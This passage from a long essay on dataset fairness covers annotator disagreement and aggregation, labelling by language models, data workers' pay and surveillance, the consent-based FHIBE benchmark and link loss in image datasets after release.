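Some curators give annotators a rule to apply instead of asking for their opinions. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), three native speakers labelled each tweet according to Twitter's policy on hateful conduct. This makes disagreement easier to interpret, but it gives whoever wrote the rule more power over the labels. It also works only if the rule is clear. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ban on "offensive language" that doesn't specify whether someone may quote such language to teach.

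Annotators can help to find such gaps. *ALTO* (2026) presents a dataset of gender-related online abuse in Arabic, French and Swahili. The researchers defined the labels themselves but met the annotators after each of the first two batches to discuss disagreements. They revised the instructions and had the annotators relabel the earlier posts.

### Agreement, and who gets removed for lack of it

Curators usually judge labels by how far annotators agree, after allowing for chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure for two annotators, is

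$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of examples on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Krippendorff's alpha works similarly, but it handles any number of annotators and missing labels.

Rare labels can make these measures misleading. If two annotators each flag 20 of 1,000 comments, with 10 flagged by both, they agree on 980 comments, or 98%. But they would agree on 96.08% by chance, so kappa is only 0.49. In their hand-labelled sample, Kunilovskaya and colleagues got a negative alpha for whether papers reported annotators' country of origin, because so few did. A curator who drops categories with low agreement may therefore drop the ones that concern small groups.

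High agreement can also come from choosing annotators who are alike. In the invented case, two annotators from group B agree about the comment 82% of the time, while two from different groups agree only 34% of the time, so a curator who wanted the highest agreement score would hire from a single group.

Many curators go further and remove annotators who disagree too often. For a dataset about computer-generated pictures of people trying on clothes, *Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback* (2026) describes several filters, one of which removed anyone who differed from the majority in more than 60% of cases. The filters cut 1.15 million labels to 432,000, and average alpha rose from 0.286 to 0.550. Some of this rise is automatic, because removing people who disagree raises agreement whether or not they were careless. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?*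 (2026) describes a similar procedure that filters each batch of labels until alpha reaches 0.6.

In the invented case, where 20% of the pool is from B, an annotator from B is in the minority 42% of the time and an annotator from A 27% of the time. If many comments are like this one, a filter on disagreement will remove careful annotators from B before those from A.

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such filters identify the right people. The test required data in which spammers, meaning annotators who answer without doing the task properly, were already identified, and only two of the 22 datasets considered were suitable. In one, 123 people rated the safety of 350 chatbot conversations, and 19 of the raters (15%) were spammers. The other was a survey of 207 crowdworkers, of whom 40 (19%) were spammers.

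The filters often removed people who held unusual views and kept the spammers. Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer. Many filters look for random answers instead, so a spammer who always clicks the most common answer can seem reliable. Removing fewer than 5% of annotators worked best. When more were removed, every method eventually moved the average labels away from those of the genuine annotators. In the survey, no filter was ever more accurate at telling spammers from genuine annotators than removing nobody.

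Fleisig and colleagues did not test whether some demographic groups were disproportionately removed by mistake. The inference that they were rests on the arithmetic above and would need its own evidence. Questions with obvious answers and records of time spent on a task are safer ways to catch spammers, since they don't penalise unusual opinions.

### What majority vote does to a gap between groups

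Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, worked out what aggregation does to fairness when each item has a true label that annotators sometimes get wrong. Their groups are the ones the items concern, for example comments that mention a minority and comments that don't. They measure unfairness by the demographic parity gap, the difference between the shares of the two groups' items that get a positive label such as "toxic":

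$$\Delta = |P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0)|$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the combined label and $A$ is the item's group. Besides majority vote, they studied Bayesian aggregation, which picks the more probable label given all the answers and how often each annotator is wrong.

Their main theorem is that the gap in the combined labels approaches the gap in the true labels as the number of annotators grows, with a bound on the difference that shrinks exponentially. For majority vote, this requires enough competent annotators. If competent annotators are right with a probability of at least ½ + ε on items from both groups, and everyone else might always be wrong, then more than 1/(1 + 2ε) of the annotators must be competent. That threshold is 71% if competent annotators are right 70% of the time, and 56% if they are right 90% of the time.

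Bayesian aggregation requires less of annotators, who only have to keep supplying information. Even someone who is reliably wrong supplies information, because the rule can reverse that person's answers. But a curator must know or estimate each annotator's error rates, which is hard without some correct labels. The theorem also requires annotators' mistakes to be independent.

Majority vote among a few annotators can widen the gap in how often comments about different groups are flagged. If five annotators each independently flag 60% of the comments about one group and 40% of those about another, the majority flags about 68% and 32%, and the gap grows from 20 points to 36.5. Singer and colleagues proved an upper limit on this growth, which is about 43 points here. In their simulations with mostly competent annotators, majority vote amplified the gap when there were fewer than about 15 annotators,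 and most datasets have three to five labels per item.

Even with a large crowd, the combined labels are only as fair as the true ones. Singer and colleagues therefore propose FairCrowd, a correction that adjusts each group's threshold for a positive label until the gap between groups is below a chosen limit. On real data about predicted reoffending and toxic comments, it kept the labels more accurate than an earlier correction did, especially under strict limits. But a small gap isn't always fair. If comments that mention a minority really are abusive more often, equalising the rates means labelling some abusive comments harmless or some harmless ones abusive.

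The theorem also can't be used to settle disputes about the true label, because whether its condition holds depends on which label is true. In the invented case, if B's view of the comment is correct, annotators from A are right only 30% of the time, and a pool with 20% B fails the condition for majority vote. If A's view is correct, the same pool meets the condition.

### Keeping more than one label

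Munir and colleagues regard majority vote as a main way in which datasets silence minorities, and they want curators to treat disagreement among annotators as information. The simplest way to do this is to publish every annotator's label along with the combined one. Later users can then choose their own rule for combining labels, although a record of one annotator's answers may make that person easier to identify.

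A model can also learn to predict the distribution of answers. If three of five annotators find a comment offensive, the target is roughly 60% instead of "offensive". In *Perspectives in Play*, Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025) trained models this way to detect hate speech, abuse, irony and the stance an article takes. On all four tasks, the predictions were closer to the spread of human answers than those of models trained on majority labels. This is unsurprising, since only the models in the first group were trained to match that spread.

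More surprisingly, the new models were usually better at predicting the majority label too. The comparison uses macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives rare and common labels equal weight. For hate speech, one model's score rose from 47.8 to 71.0. However, a model that always answered "not hate speech" would also score 47.8, so the ordinary model had apparently learned nothing useful, and better training might have closed much of the gap. On the abuse data, one of the two models did better with majority labels, which Muscato and colleagues attribute to higher agreement among the annotators. The other model did better with distributions on the same data, so agreement can't be the whole explanation.

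Another approach is to model groups of annotators. Munir and colleagues describe jury learning, in which the user of a model chooses the demographic make-up of an imagined jury and the model predicts its verdict. Changing the jury changed 14% of toxicity decisions. The method requires data on each annotator's background, which many datasets lack.

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) group annotators without that data by clustering people who tend to give the same labels. They calculate the agreement between each pair of annotators, usually as Cohen's kappa, and treat one minus that number as the distance between the two. An algorithm then sorts the annotators into a few clusters, usually three. Each cluster gets its own majority label for each item, and a model learns to predict all the clusters' labels at once.

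Belay and colleagues used 40 sentiment, emotion and hate speech datasets in 18 languages, most of them African. Clustering made a difference in 15 datasets, where the pool of annotators was larger than the number who labeled each item. The averages below are macro-F1 scores on these 15. The models of individual annotators and of clusters share one network with a separate output for each annotator or cluster.

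| What the model learned | All 15 datasets | Without three failed baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 52.7 | 57.7 |
| Each annotator's labels | 57.2 | 60.7 |
| Each cluster's labels | 64.1 | 63.6 |

The clustered models beat the majority-label models on all 15 datasets. But on three of them (Nigerian Pidgin, Mozambican Portuguese and English hate speech), the majority-label model scored almost the same as a model that always gives the most common answer. Without these three, the average advantage falls from 11.4 points to about 6.

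Belay and colleagues also scored every model by how well it predicted the majority label, and took a majority vote over the clusters to get the final answer. So their results are good evidence that disagreement contains information worth training on. They don't show that the final answer reflects a minority's view, because if group B formed one of three clusters, the other two could still outvote it every time.

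### When one label is enough

Keeping every answer would be a mistake for some tasks. Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three sources of disagreement that majority vote treats alike. Annotators may misunderstand the task or do it badly, which calls for training and quality control. The instructions may be ambiguous, which calls for clearer ones. Annotators may also hold different values, in which case someone has to decide how to take several views into account. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity and differences in values are hard to separate, because clarifying a rule often means choosing between values.

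Where a question has a right answer, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, a single label is usually best. *Minority Reports* (2025) describes an image-labelling system that predicts which annotators are likely to disagree with the majority on an image and cancels those assignments. This could cut costs by 35% while keeping more than 99.9% of the majority labels. The main causes of minority answers were ambiguous images, differences between workers and tiredness during a shift. The saving seems sensible for such a task, but on the comment in the invented case, the same system would tend to cancel the assignments of annotators from B.

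Even when there is a right answer, most annotators may make the same mistake about one group, as strangers might when guessing ages. Keeping every annotator's label would then add little, and the curator would need a more accurate source of labels.

Questions about how people react, such as whether a comment is offensive or a joke is funny, may have no single correct answer, so there is a strong case for keeping individual answers or their distribution. Moderation under a published policy falls between these questions and factual ones. The policy sets the answer, so one label per post makes sense, but persistent disagreement among careful annotators is a reason to re-examine the policy.

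Critics of group-based methods also object that demographic traits predict individual judgements poorly. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, calls the evidence for using these traits mixed. This weakens the case for guessing how a particular woman or a particular Black annotator would answer, but it weakens the case for a varied pool much less. Suppose that 55% of one group and 45% of another find a comment offensive. A curator who knows someone's group can guess that person's answer correctly only 55% of the time. Yet a majority of five annotators would call the comment offensive 59% of the time if all five came from the first group and 41% of the time if they came from the second, which is a large difference over a million such comments.

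Even when a dataset keeps each annotator's label, someone must still decide how to use them. A website either removes a comment or leaves it up, and a 60% to 40% split in the labels doesn't settle which. The user of jury learning has to pick a jury, and the user of FairCrowd has to pick a limit. Keeping the separate labels postpones the decision, which makes it easier to see and revise than one made when the dataset is built.

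### Labels from language models

Curators increasingly use language models to label data. This can work well for tasks with clear answers. The model that Kunilovskaya and colleagues used to extract facts from papers agreed with a carefully checked set of labels (alpha 0.61) slightly more than two people agreed with each other (0.59).

Models can also estimate what a group of people thinks. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, used 120 online comments, each of which at least 50 members of a group had rated as toxic or not. They asked other people and several models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each comment toxic. The models' estimates were more accurate than those of individual people, including people from the group in question, who tended to guess too low. For women's views, a single model estimate was about as accurate as the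 average of three to five women's own ratings.

That is useful, but a model can be more accurate than the handful of labels that most datasets collect and still be far off for many comments. If 60% of a group finds a comment toxic, the average of five yes-or-no ratings has a typical error of 22 percentage points, compared with 7 points for 50 ratings. Amin and colleagues expect models to do worse for small or very specific groups, because the models were trained on less text about them, and think people remain necessary where the affected group has a right to take part. They also found that letting a model reason at length could make its estimates worse, because it began to apply a definition of toxicity instead of estimating what people think.

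It is harder to establish whose judgements a model reproduces when nobody specifies a group. Munir and colleagues cite studies in which models sided with managers and decision-makers over people affected by a decision, and underestimated insults that disabled people recognised. These findings cover particular models and tasks, and newer models may differ.

The evidence on disagreement is more consistent. *Beyond Consensus* reports that models' judgements vary less than human ones, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that models agree with one another more than people do, so high agreement among them may only reflect shared biases. When Amin and colleagues asked one model the same question several times, the answers were so similar that averaging them helped very little, so repeated answers from one model don't recreate a varied crowd.

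*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gives a more favourable account of LLM annotation. It compared 13 models with human coders and found that the models differed from people mainly on texts that people also disagreed about. It attributes these disagreements largely to ambiguity in the texts or the instructions. But a comment that offends group B but not group A would also divide people, without being ambiguous to either group. A curator who checks models only on undisputed texts would miss the cases where the choice of annotator matters.

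Having people check a model's labels is a common safeguard, but it is weaker than it sounds because the labels can influence the people checking them. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowdworkers mark the themes in excerpts from community conversations about subjects such as vaccines and housing. Some worked alone and others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. Workers who saw suggestions were no faster, but they were generally more confident and often adopted the suggestions, which significantly changed the distribution of labels.

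The models then appeared more accurate when Schroeder and colleagues scored them against labels that the models' suggestions had influenced. A curator who uses suggestions can guard against this by having some people label a random sample without seeing the suggestions, and evaluating the model only on that sample.

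## Consent, pay and credit: whether fair treatment is part of a fair dataset

Suppose two teams build identical datasets for the age estimator, each with 10,000 photographs labeled by age and skin tone. The first team asked everyone in the photographs for permission, paid them, and paid its annotators $15 an hour. The second copied the photographs from the web without asking and paid its annotators $2 an hour. Models trained on the two datasets would make the same errors on the same customers, and an audit of the files could not show which team had produced which dataset.

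If fairness is only a matter of composition, the two datasets are equally fair. The first is fairer by the definition that Zhao and colleagues drew from their interviews, because process fairness covers the treatment of the people behind the data. The second team's methods did not harm the dataset's contents, so the example involves only the moral claim, not the causal one. Most people would agree that the second team treated people worse, but they may disagree about whether that makes its dataset less fair or only means that the team behaved badly.

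### What data workers report

Figures for the United States come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published in September 2025 by the Alphabet Workers Union-Communications Workers of America (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity. The two groups surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them.

The respondents earned a median of $15 an hour and had a median of 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year. Two thirds of the respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30% received any pay for this time. A worker with the median wage and hours who also waits eight hours unpaid earns $435 for 37 hours, or $11.76 an hour. Just over half of the respondents had taken unpaid qualification tests. Vendors had suspended 31% of them at some point, usually without pay.

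The union tested the questionnaire on its own members, then shared it through social media and worker networks, so people with a grievance were probably more likely to see it and answer. The sample is small, and some of the figures are inconsistent. Independent contractors make up 23% of respondents in one passage and 19% in another. Respondents named 28 US vendors, so the survey is good evidence that low pay and unpaid waiting exist at a range of them, but its median wage can't be taken to represent the whole US workforce.

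AWU-CWA and TechEquity also conclude that US data workers face conditions similar to those in the Global South, but they surveyed nobody there, and other evidence suggests a large difference. The news agency AFP reports that most data labellers live in low-wage countries and that pay is typically much higher in America and Europe. Fairwork, a research project that rates digital labour platforms, surveyed crowdworkers around the world. Silva reports in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* that it found substantially worse conditions in the Global South, even when people did the same tasks for the same client.

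Personal accounts cover some of what surveys miss. FES, a German political foundation, describes testimony from a Venezuelan worker who was paid in gift cards and had to trade them for usable money, and from data workers in Nairobi who turned to dangerous drugs to cope with reviewing violent material every day. These accounts show what can happen to data workers, but they don't establish how common such experiences are.

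Many people also want this work. US respondents valued being able to stay at home and set their own hours, and 34% had a disability. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes a European survey completed by more than 5,000 people. Researchers distributed it as a small paid task on several platforms, so it did not depend on union contacts. Many respondents were highly educated but had trouble entering the ordinary labour market, often because they were migrants or cared for relatives. People with few alternatives may be glad of a badly paid job, so their wanting the work is weak evidence that the pay is fair.

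Silva of SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, used public sources to identify at least 30 vendors that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Fairwork had assessed four of them and given each less than 5 out of 10. Only two of the four guaranteed the minimum wage. Appen, one of the vendors, replied that it had since introduced rates that pay every contributor at least the equivalent of the local minimum wage. Scale AI called Fairwork's evaluation "overly subjective in key areas" and said it had safeguards to keep earnings at or above the local minimum. Amazon referred to the standards it sets for all suppliers.

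### The complaints against Scale AI

Pay is only one part of how a vendor treats its workers. On 27 October 2026, noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, filed five complaints against Scale AI with regulators in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. They concern Outlier, Scale AI's platform where people write prompts and rank chatbot answers. Outlier has more than 900,000 freelance workers, according to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*.

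Noyb alleges that Outlier breached the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, by letting third-party trackers follow people while they worked, making them repeat biometric identity checks, and failing to answer their requests for their own data. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that the French complaint alleges one analytics tool recorded cursor movements and typing. Each complaint is on behalf of a single worker, according to Rijo's *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (2026), and no regulator had ruled on any of them when they became public.

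Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It told Reuters that it discloses its practices and requires consent to them, and that it needs the tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential material and pay people accurately.

Consent means less when a worker's income depends on giving it. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, in the newsletter Popular AI (2026), examines Scale AI's notice about a tool that takes a screenshot about once a minute on some projects. Scale AI's stated legal ground for the tool is its "legitimate interests", which is different from consent. Workers may refuse the tool and stay on the platform, but they can't do paid sessions on projects that require it. The notice covers only this tool, so it doesn't settle what the separate, disputed trackers collected or on what legal ground.

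Five complaints can't establish how Outlier treats 900,000 people, and the company's concern about fraud is real. A curator who pays extra for photographs of people from a particular region has to check that applicants come from there. The fairness problem is how much information the check collects, who else receives it, and whether a worker can refuse without losing pay.

### What vendors keep from curators

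Curators who want workers to be paid fairly may be unable to check whether they are. One participant in the study by Zhao and colleagues believed that a vendor adjusted its pay sensibly between countries but couldn't get exact numbers, because the vendor treated them as confidential. Vendors may also withhold workers' locations and demographic details. Another participant found that a platform's design prevented curators from collecting feedback directly from workers.

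The price on a vendor's invoice is a poor guide to what annotators earn per hour. If a vendor charges 25 cents per label and passes 15 cents on to the worker, someone who completes 60 labels in an hour earns $9. If tasks are available for only 40 minutes of that hour, the worker earns $6. To know whether this meets a minimum wage, the curator needs to know the worker's share, the time each label takes and the unpaid waiting time. If the vendor withholds information about its workers, the curator also cannot check whether the annotators include the groups whose judgement matters.

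On other platforms, the curator sets the price of each task. One participant called this "a crazy system" because it leaves fair pay to individual researchers, who save money by offering less. But it also means that researchers can't blame the vendor for low pay. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024) similarly says that "requesters", the people who post tasks, arguably have the most influence, because platforms depend on them for profit and workers depend on them for employment.

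Outsiders and workers know even less. Silva reports that in 2025, Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which annotation services they used. Okinyi and Oyange (2026), of the African Content Moderators Union, used GDPR requests to obtain the employment contracts and non-disclosure agreements of content moderators in Kenya and Nigeria, who had never received these documents themselves.

Secrecy also deprives people of credit. One US worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that non-disclosure agreements prevent workers from describing their work in detail, which hurts their résumés. Discussions of credit in machine learning more often concern curators, but for an annotator, credit may simply mean being able to tell the next employer about a year's work. Publishing every annotator's name could expose people who labelled abuse or political material, so a curator would do better to let each annotator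 choose whether to be named.

### Making FHIBE

Xiang and colleagues tried to build a dataset much as the first team in the example did. Their fairness benchmark, FHIBE, covers 1,981 people from 81 countries or areas.

Three data vendors recruited adults, who took a short English test to check that they could understand the terms. Participants signed a consent form describing how others would use their images and what biometric information the images contained, then submitted up to ten photographs of themselves. Participants can withdraw later and keep the payment. To avoid pressure, Xiang and colleagues banned bonuses for recruiting others and told vendors to give only technical help with signing up, in case helpers rushed people past the consent form. They used an image generator to paint over bystanders who had not agreed to appear.

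Vendors had to pay image subjects and crowdsourced annotators at least the local minimum wage, and the median payment for image subjects was 12 times that. These figures are based on the vendors' reported rates and estimates of how long each task took. Even at 12 times the minimum wage, a 15-minute task pays only $3 where the minimum is $1 an hour.

| | |
|---|---|
| Images bought from vendors | 28,703 |
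| Images released | 10,318 |
| Cost of the images | about $308,500 |
| Fixed costs (checking, legal services, data platform) | about $450,000 |
| Total per released image | about $74 |

The total leaves out the time of 25 researchers, engineers and managers, who worked at least part-time on the project at various points over two to three years.

The cost per image is so high partly because the team discarded almost two thirds of what it bought. Of the 28,703 images, 6,868 were of poor quality or didn't meet the specifications, and another 5,855 had problems with their consent or copyright forms. The team also removed 3,848 images because it suspected that the person submitting them was not the person shown. It then picked 400 of the remaining people at random, searched for their photographs online and found those of 14. It removed these too, but if the rate was the same among the people it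 didn't search for, the photographs of more than 50 others may also have been online. A photograph can be online for innocent reasons, so finding one doesn't prove that someone else submitted it. Still, even an expensive consent process can't guarantee that everyone in a crowdsourced dataset agreed to be in it.

FHIBE's images also vary less than scraped ones. FHIBE got 70 on the Vendi score, which is higher for more varied collections. Three datasets collected without consent scored between 86 and 151, and two others collected with consent scored 29 and 42. People in FHIBE tend to stand close to the camera and near the centre of the picture, which probably helps explain why many models did better on it than on scraped benchmarks. A good score on FHIBE may therefore overstate how well a model would do on messier photographs. About 10,000 images can be enough for evaluating models, which is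 FHIBE's purpose, but training a large model takes far more.

### What contributors are owed

The simplest argument for process fairness is that if others benefit from a burden someone bears, it seems fair for that person to have agreed to it and to receive a reasonable share of the benefits. Data subjects risk having strangers identify them or use their faces for purposes they dislike. Annotators may have to look at violence and abuse. Of the US respondents, 62% said their employer offered no mental health support, and 11% said they would lose their job if they didn't sign a consent form for sensitive content. Curators and companies get most of the benefits, as publications or products.

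Annotators' acceptance of a wage is some reason to think they already get their share, especially when they value flexible work, but it isn't conclusive. An annotator who agreed to $15 an hour may not have known about the eight unpaid hours of waiting, and freelancers who train chatbots can't easily negotiate over tracking software. Acceptance also can't justify how the second team treats its data subjects, because they never agreed to anything.

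Some people may not want to be in a dataset even on good terms. *Data, Power and Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) quotes the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, who asks what it means for people in an unjust society to be included "and hence more accurately identifiable". A member of a heavily policed minority could reasonably prefer that face recognition work badly on her. Curators who respect that choice may end up with a less balanced dataset. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the people invited, and 40% of the group refuse while only 10% of everyone else do. The group's share of the dataset is then 6/(6 + 81), or 6.9%. The curators can invite more people from the group or offer better safeguards, but they are no longer asking for consent if they treat refusal as a problem to overcome.

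### Whether better treatment improves the data

Fair treatment would matter even to someone who cares only about composition if it led to better data, and some working conditions plausibly affect labels. Among the US respondents, 69% had target times for their tasks, and more than half of those felt the targets were often too short for accurate work. One described being paid for only five minutes to check a video that could be three hours long. Most respondents also said they sometimes or often got tasks without enough training. These are workers' own judgements, and AWU-CWA and TechEquity did not compare the accuracy of labels produced under different conditions. The judgements are consistent with the experiment by Sap and colleagues, in which changing only the instructions altered how often people called a tweet offensive.

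The evidence that higher pay makes labels more accurate is weaker. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Mason and Watts offered online workers different amounts for the same simple tasks. Workers who were paid more completed more tasks but were no more accurate. Better pay could still help in ways a short experiment can't detect, for example by keeping experienced annotators in the job. The US respondents had been with their current employer for a median of one year. For now, a curator has better grounds for expecting more accurate labels from realistic deadlines and clear instructions than from a higher wage.

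Fair pay may have brought bad data into FHIBE. Xiang and colleagues speculate that the minimum wage rule led some people to falsely claim to live in richer countries, and that higher payments for groups that were hard to recruit, such as older people, led others to submit someone else's photographs. The suspicious images did show older people and people with lighter skin more often than the other images did, but the team couldn't establish why anyone submitted them.

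So the causal argument supports some parts of process fairness and may count against others.

### When only the procedure can be fair

There is a further argument for cases where nobody can say independently what the right contents are. The philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), distinguished three relations between a procedure and its outcome:

- In perfect procedural justice, there is an independent standard for a fair outcome and a procedure that is sure to achieve it. If equal slices of a cake are fair, the person who cuts the cake takes the last slice.
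- In imperfect procedural justice, the standard exists but no procedure always meets it. A criminal trial should convict only the guilty, yet a careful trial can still go wrong.
- In pure procedural justice, there is no independent standard, and the outcome is fair because people actually followed a fair procedure. If gamblers freely make a series of fair bets, whatever division of the money results is fair.

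Recording ages for the age estimator is a case of imperfect procedural justice, because everyone has a real age and a good procedure usually records it correctly. Contested categories are closer to pure procedural justice, because no fact determines how many ancestry categories a dataset should have, or whether a comment that offends one group and amuses another should be labeled "offensive". The people affected have less reason to complain about the result if they helped choose the categories and write the rules than if a few engineers decided for them.

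This is a good argument for giving people a say, but it applies to fewer cases than it first appears to. Few categories are contested in every respect. If a committee followed an impeccable procedure and adopted a slur as the name of a group, the category would still be unfair. The argument also requires fair conditions like those of Rawls's gamblers, who start from a fair position and bet freely. A consultation is hardly fair if some members can lose their income for disagreeing.

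The argument also doesn't lead directly to fair pay or consent to being photographed. It does bear on working conditions, because annotators who are afraid to speak can't contribute much to a decision. A worker with post-traumatic stress told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the worst part of the job was having to stay silent for fear of being fired. Someone in that position is unlikely to tell a client that its categories make no sense.

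### Is this fairness under the wrong name?

A sceptic could accept all these duties and still object to calling them dataset fairness. On this view, low wages are a matter for labour ethics and unauthorised photographs for privacy ethics. Both fields already have their own laws and experts, so relabelling their problems achieves nothing.

The sceptic is largely right that underpayment belongs to the file's history rather than to the file itself. Deleting every copy of the second team's file would not help its annotators, because the team owes them money. But the file also contains photographs that the team copied without consent, and everyone who uses it is using those people's faces without their permission. Even someone who had no part in collecting the data therefore has a reason not to use it. The two invented datasets do differ in fairness, because the lack of consent persists for as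 long as people use the file.

Leaving the matter to labour law also has a practical problem. US data workers who count as independent contractors have no right to a minimum wage or overtime pay, so there may be nobody ensuring that they are paid fairly. The curator, meanwhile, often chooses the vendor, the deadline and the price.

Fairness already has several statistical meanings, and it becomes harder to measure when the word covers too much. If a company calls its dataset fair, a buyer should be able to tell whether that refers to error rates or wages. Even FHIBE's full name, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, doesn't specify which kind of fairness is meant. An overall score would make things worse. A dataset with 9 out of 10 for pay and 3 for composition would have the same average as one with 6 for both, though the first might be useless for checking errors on dark-skinned women.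 These are objections to a single label or score, and curators can avoid both by reporting composition, process and release separately.

Cost is the most serious objection. FHIBE's vendors charged about $30 for each image that the team eventually released. At that rate, a million images would cost $30 million, and a collection the size of ImageNet, which has 14 million images, would cost about $420 million. Larger orders would probably cost less per image, and FHIBE's labels are unusually detailed. GeoDE, which Xiang and colleagues mention, cost only $1.08 for each of its 61,940 images, but those images don't show people and so need far fewer safeguards. At either price, asking everyone who appears in a dataset of billions of web pages for consent would be unaffordable.

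Decent wages are much more affordable. In the invented case, suppose each of the 10,000 photographs gets three labels and each label takes one minute. That is 500 hours of work, which costs $1,000 at $2 an hour and $7,500 at $15, a difference of 65 cents per photograph. The largest training sets contain billions of web pages, but people label only a small part of them or rank a chatbot's answers, so the size of these sets is no excuse for underpaying those workers.

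High cost doesn't make it fair to take data without asking. Scraped data is cheap partly because the people in it supply it for nothing. But if individual consent were required everywhere, a university or a small language community might be unable to build a dataset at all, which would leave even more of the work to wealthy institutions. It seems reasonable to start by demanding full consent and payment where few people are involved and the risks to each are high, as with faces or medical records. Most evaluation datasets are also small enough for this.

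### Power and ethics washing

Miceli, Posada and Yang object to the word "bias" because they regard power as the real issue, including power over the conditions in which people produce data. On this view, consent, pay and a dataset's categories should be considered together, because the same clients can often dictate all three.

Silva recounts a case that supports part of this. US workers at Appen who helped to train Google's AI model won a pay rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour, with support from the Alphabet Workers Union. About a year later, in 2024, Google ended its contract with Appen. The contract had brought in about 30% of Appen's revenue, and the company cut at least 100 direct employees. Google said it wanted to improve efficiency and would move the work to new suppliers. The timing doesn't prove that Google ended the contract because of the pay rise, but any vendor that depends so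 heavily on one client would hesitate to grant another rise.

The concept of power explains why problems persist after researchers have described them and helps identify who could fix them, but it should not replace the concept of bias. A cooperative of well-paid annotators who fully control their instructions could still label African American Language as rude more often than other English, and someone would have to measure the labels to find out. In the US health programme, changing the target label reduced the bias without any change in who ran the hospitals.

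The curators whom Zhao and colleagues interviewed worried about ethics washing, where an organisation advertises its fairness without changing much. One called the language of fairness "simply external lip service". Another said that big companies take up responsible AI for marketing and drop it for something newer. A wider definition of fairness gives such companies more to advertise. They could point to their consent forms when asked about error rates, or to a balanced dataset when asked about wages.

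Vague promises are hard to disprove, so curators should make claims specific enough to be proved wrong. A company that says "We value our annotators" has committed to nothing, but if it says that every annotator earned at least $15 an hour, including time spent waiting for tasks, a single payslip could show that the claim is false. Publishing costs also helps, because it lets others judge whether the promised wages were possible. When Xiang and colleagues compared FHIBE with 27 other image datasets of people, they found cost information for only one, the Chicago Face Database, whose participants were paid $20 each.

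## Upkeep: what happens to fairness after release

A dataset changes after release, however carefully the team balanced its photographs and treated the people involved. Links stop working, some categories go out of use, volunteers withdraw their consent, and users find wrong labels or illegal images. Other people copy the files, alter them and use them for purposes the team never considered. Upkeep means correcting, replacing, updating, tracking and withdrawing data in response.

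### Datasets made of links

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions or labels, and each user downloads the pictures from the sites that host them. *Incidents1M*, a collection of disaster pictures, takes this form because of copyright and bandwidth, according to *Theia* (2026). Publishing a list of links carries less legal risk than publishing copies of other people's photographs, which can infringe copyright. LAION (2024), a non-profit organisation that publishes a list of more than five billion images, stresses in a disclaimer that it has never distributed image content.

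The drawback is that the curators no longer control what is in the dataset. A site's owner can delete a picture, move it or block automatic downloads. *Public Domain 12M* (Meyer, Padgett and colleagues, 2024) cites a Pew Research figure that about 38% of the web pages that existed in 2013 were gone a decade later. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that about 10% of the links its researchers tried in LAION's list were dead roughly a year after LAION assembled it.

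Like a filter, link loss changes a dataset's composition if it affects one group more than the others. In an invented dataset of 10,000 linked images, 2,000 show people from group B. Over a few years, 40% of B's images and 10% of the others disappear:

| | Group B | Everyone else | Total | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 20% |
| Disappeared | 800 | 800 | 1,600 | |
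| Remaining | 1,200 | 7,200 | 8,400 | 14.3% |

This could happen if many of B's pictures were on one photo-sharing site that closed. Some of the curators Zhao and colleagues interviewed worried about platforms changing hands or losing popularity, and gave Twitter as an example. Published rates of link loss aren't broken down by group, so the 40% and 10% are assumptions, and real gaps may be smaller.

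Replacing dead links may not restore the balance. The software described in *Theia* replaces them with links from a reserve of 1.7 million until the dataset reaches its planned size. If the reserve in the invented case started with the same 20% share of group B and lost links at the same unequal rates, the user would have 10,000 working images, but only about 1,430 would show group B. That is about 570 fewer than a 20% share, and checking the total would not reveal the shortfall.

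The loss can also distort evaluation. Suppose a model's error rate is 15% on group B and 5% on everyone else. Its overall error is 7.0% on the original images and 6.4% on the remaining ones, so a team that tests the same model a few years later will think it has improved.

Links do have one advantage for the people in the pictures, because someone who deletes her photograph from her own website also removes it from every later download, without having to find the curator. Teams that downloaded it earlier still have it, though, so two teams with the same list may have different data. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) also warns of data poisoning, in which an attacker puts a harmful picture at an address on the list. In early 2023, LAION calculated a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, for each image to detect such swaps.

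### When the file stays the same

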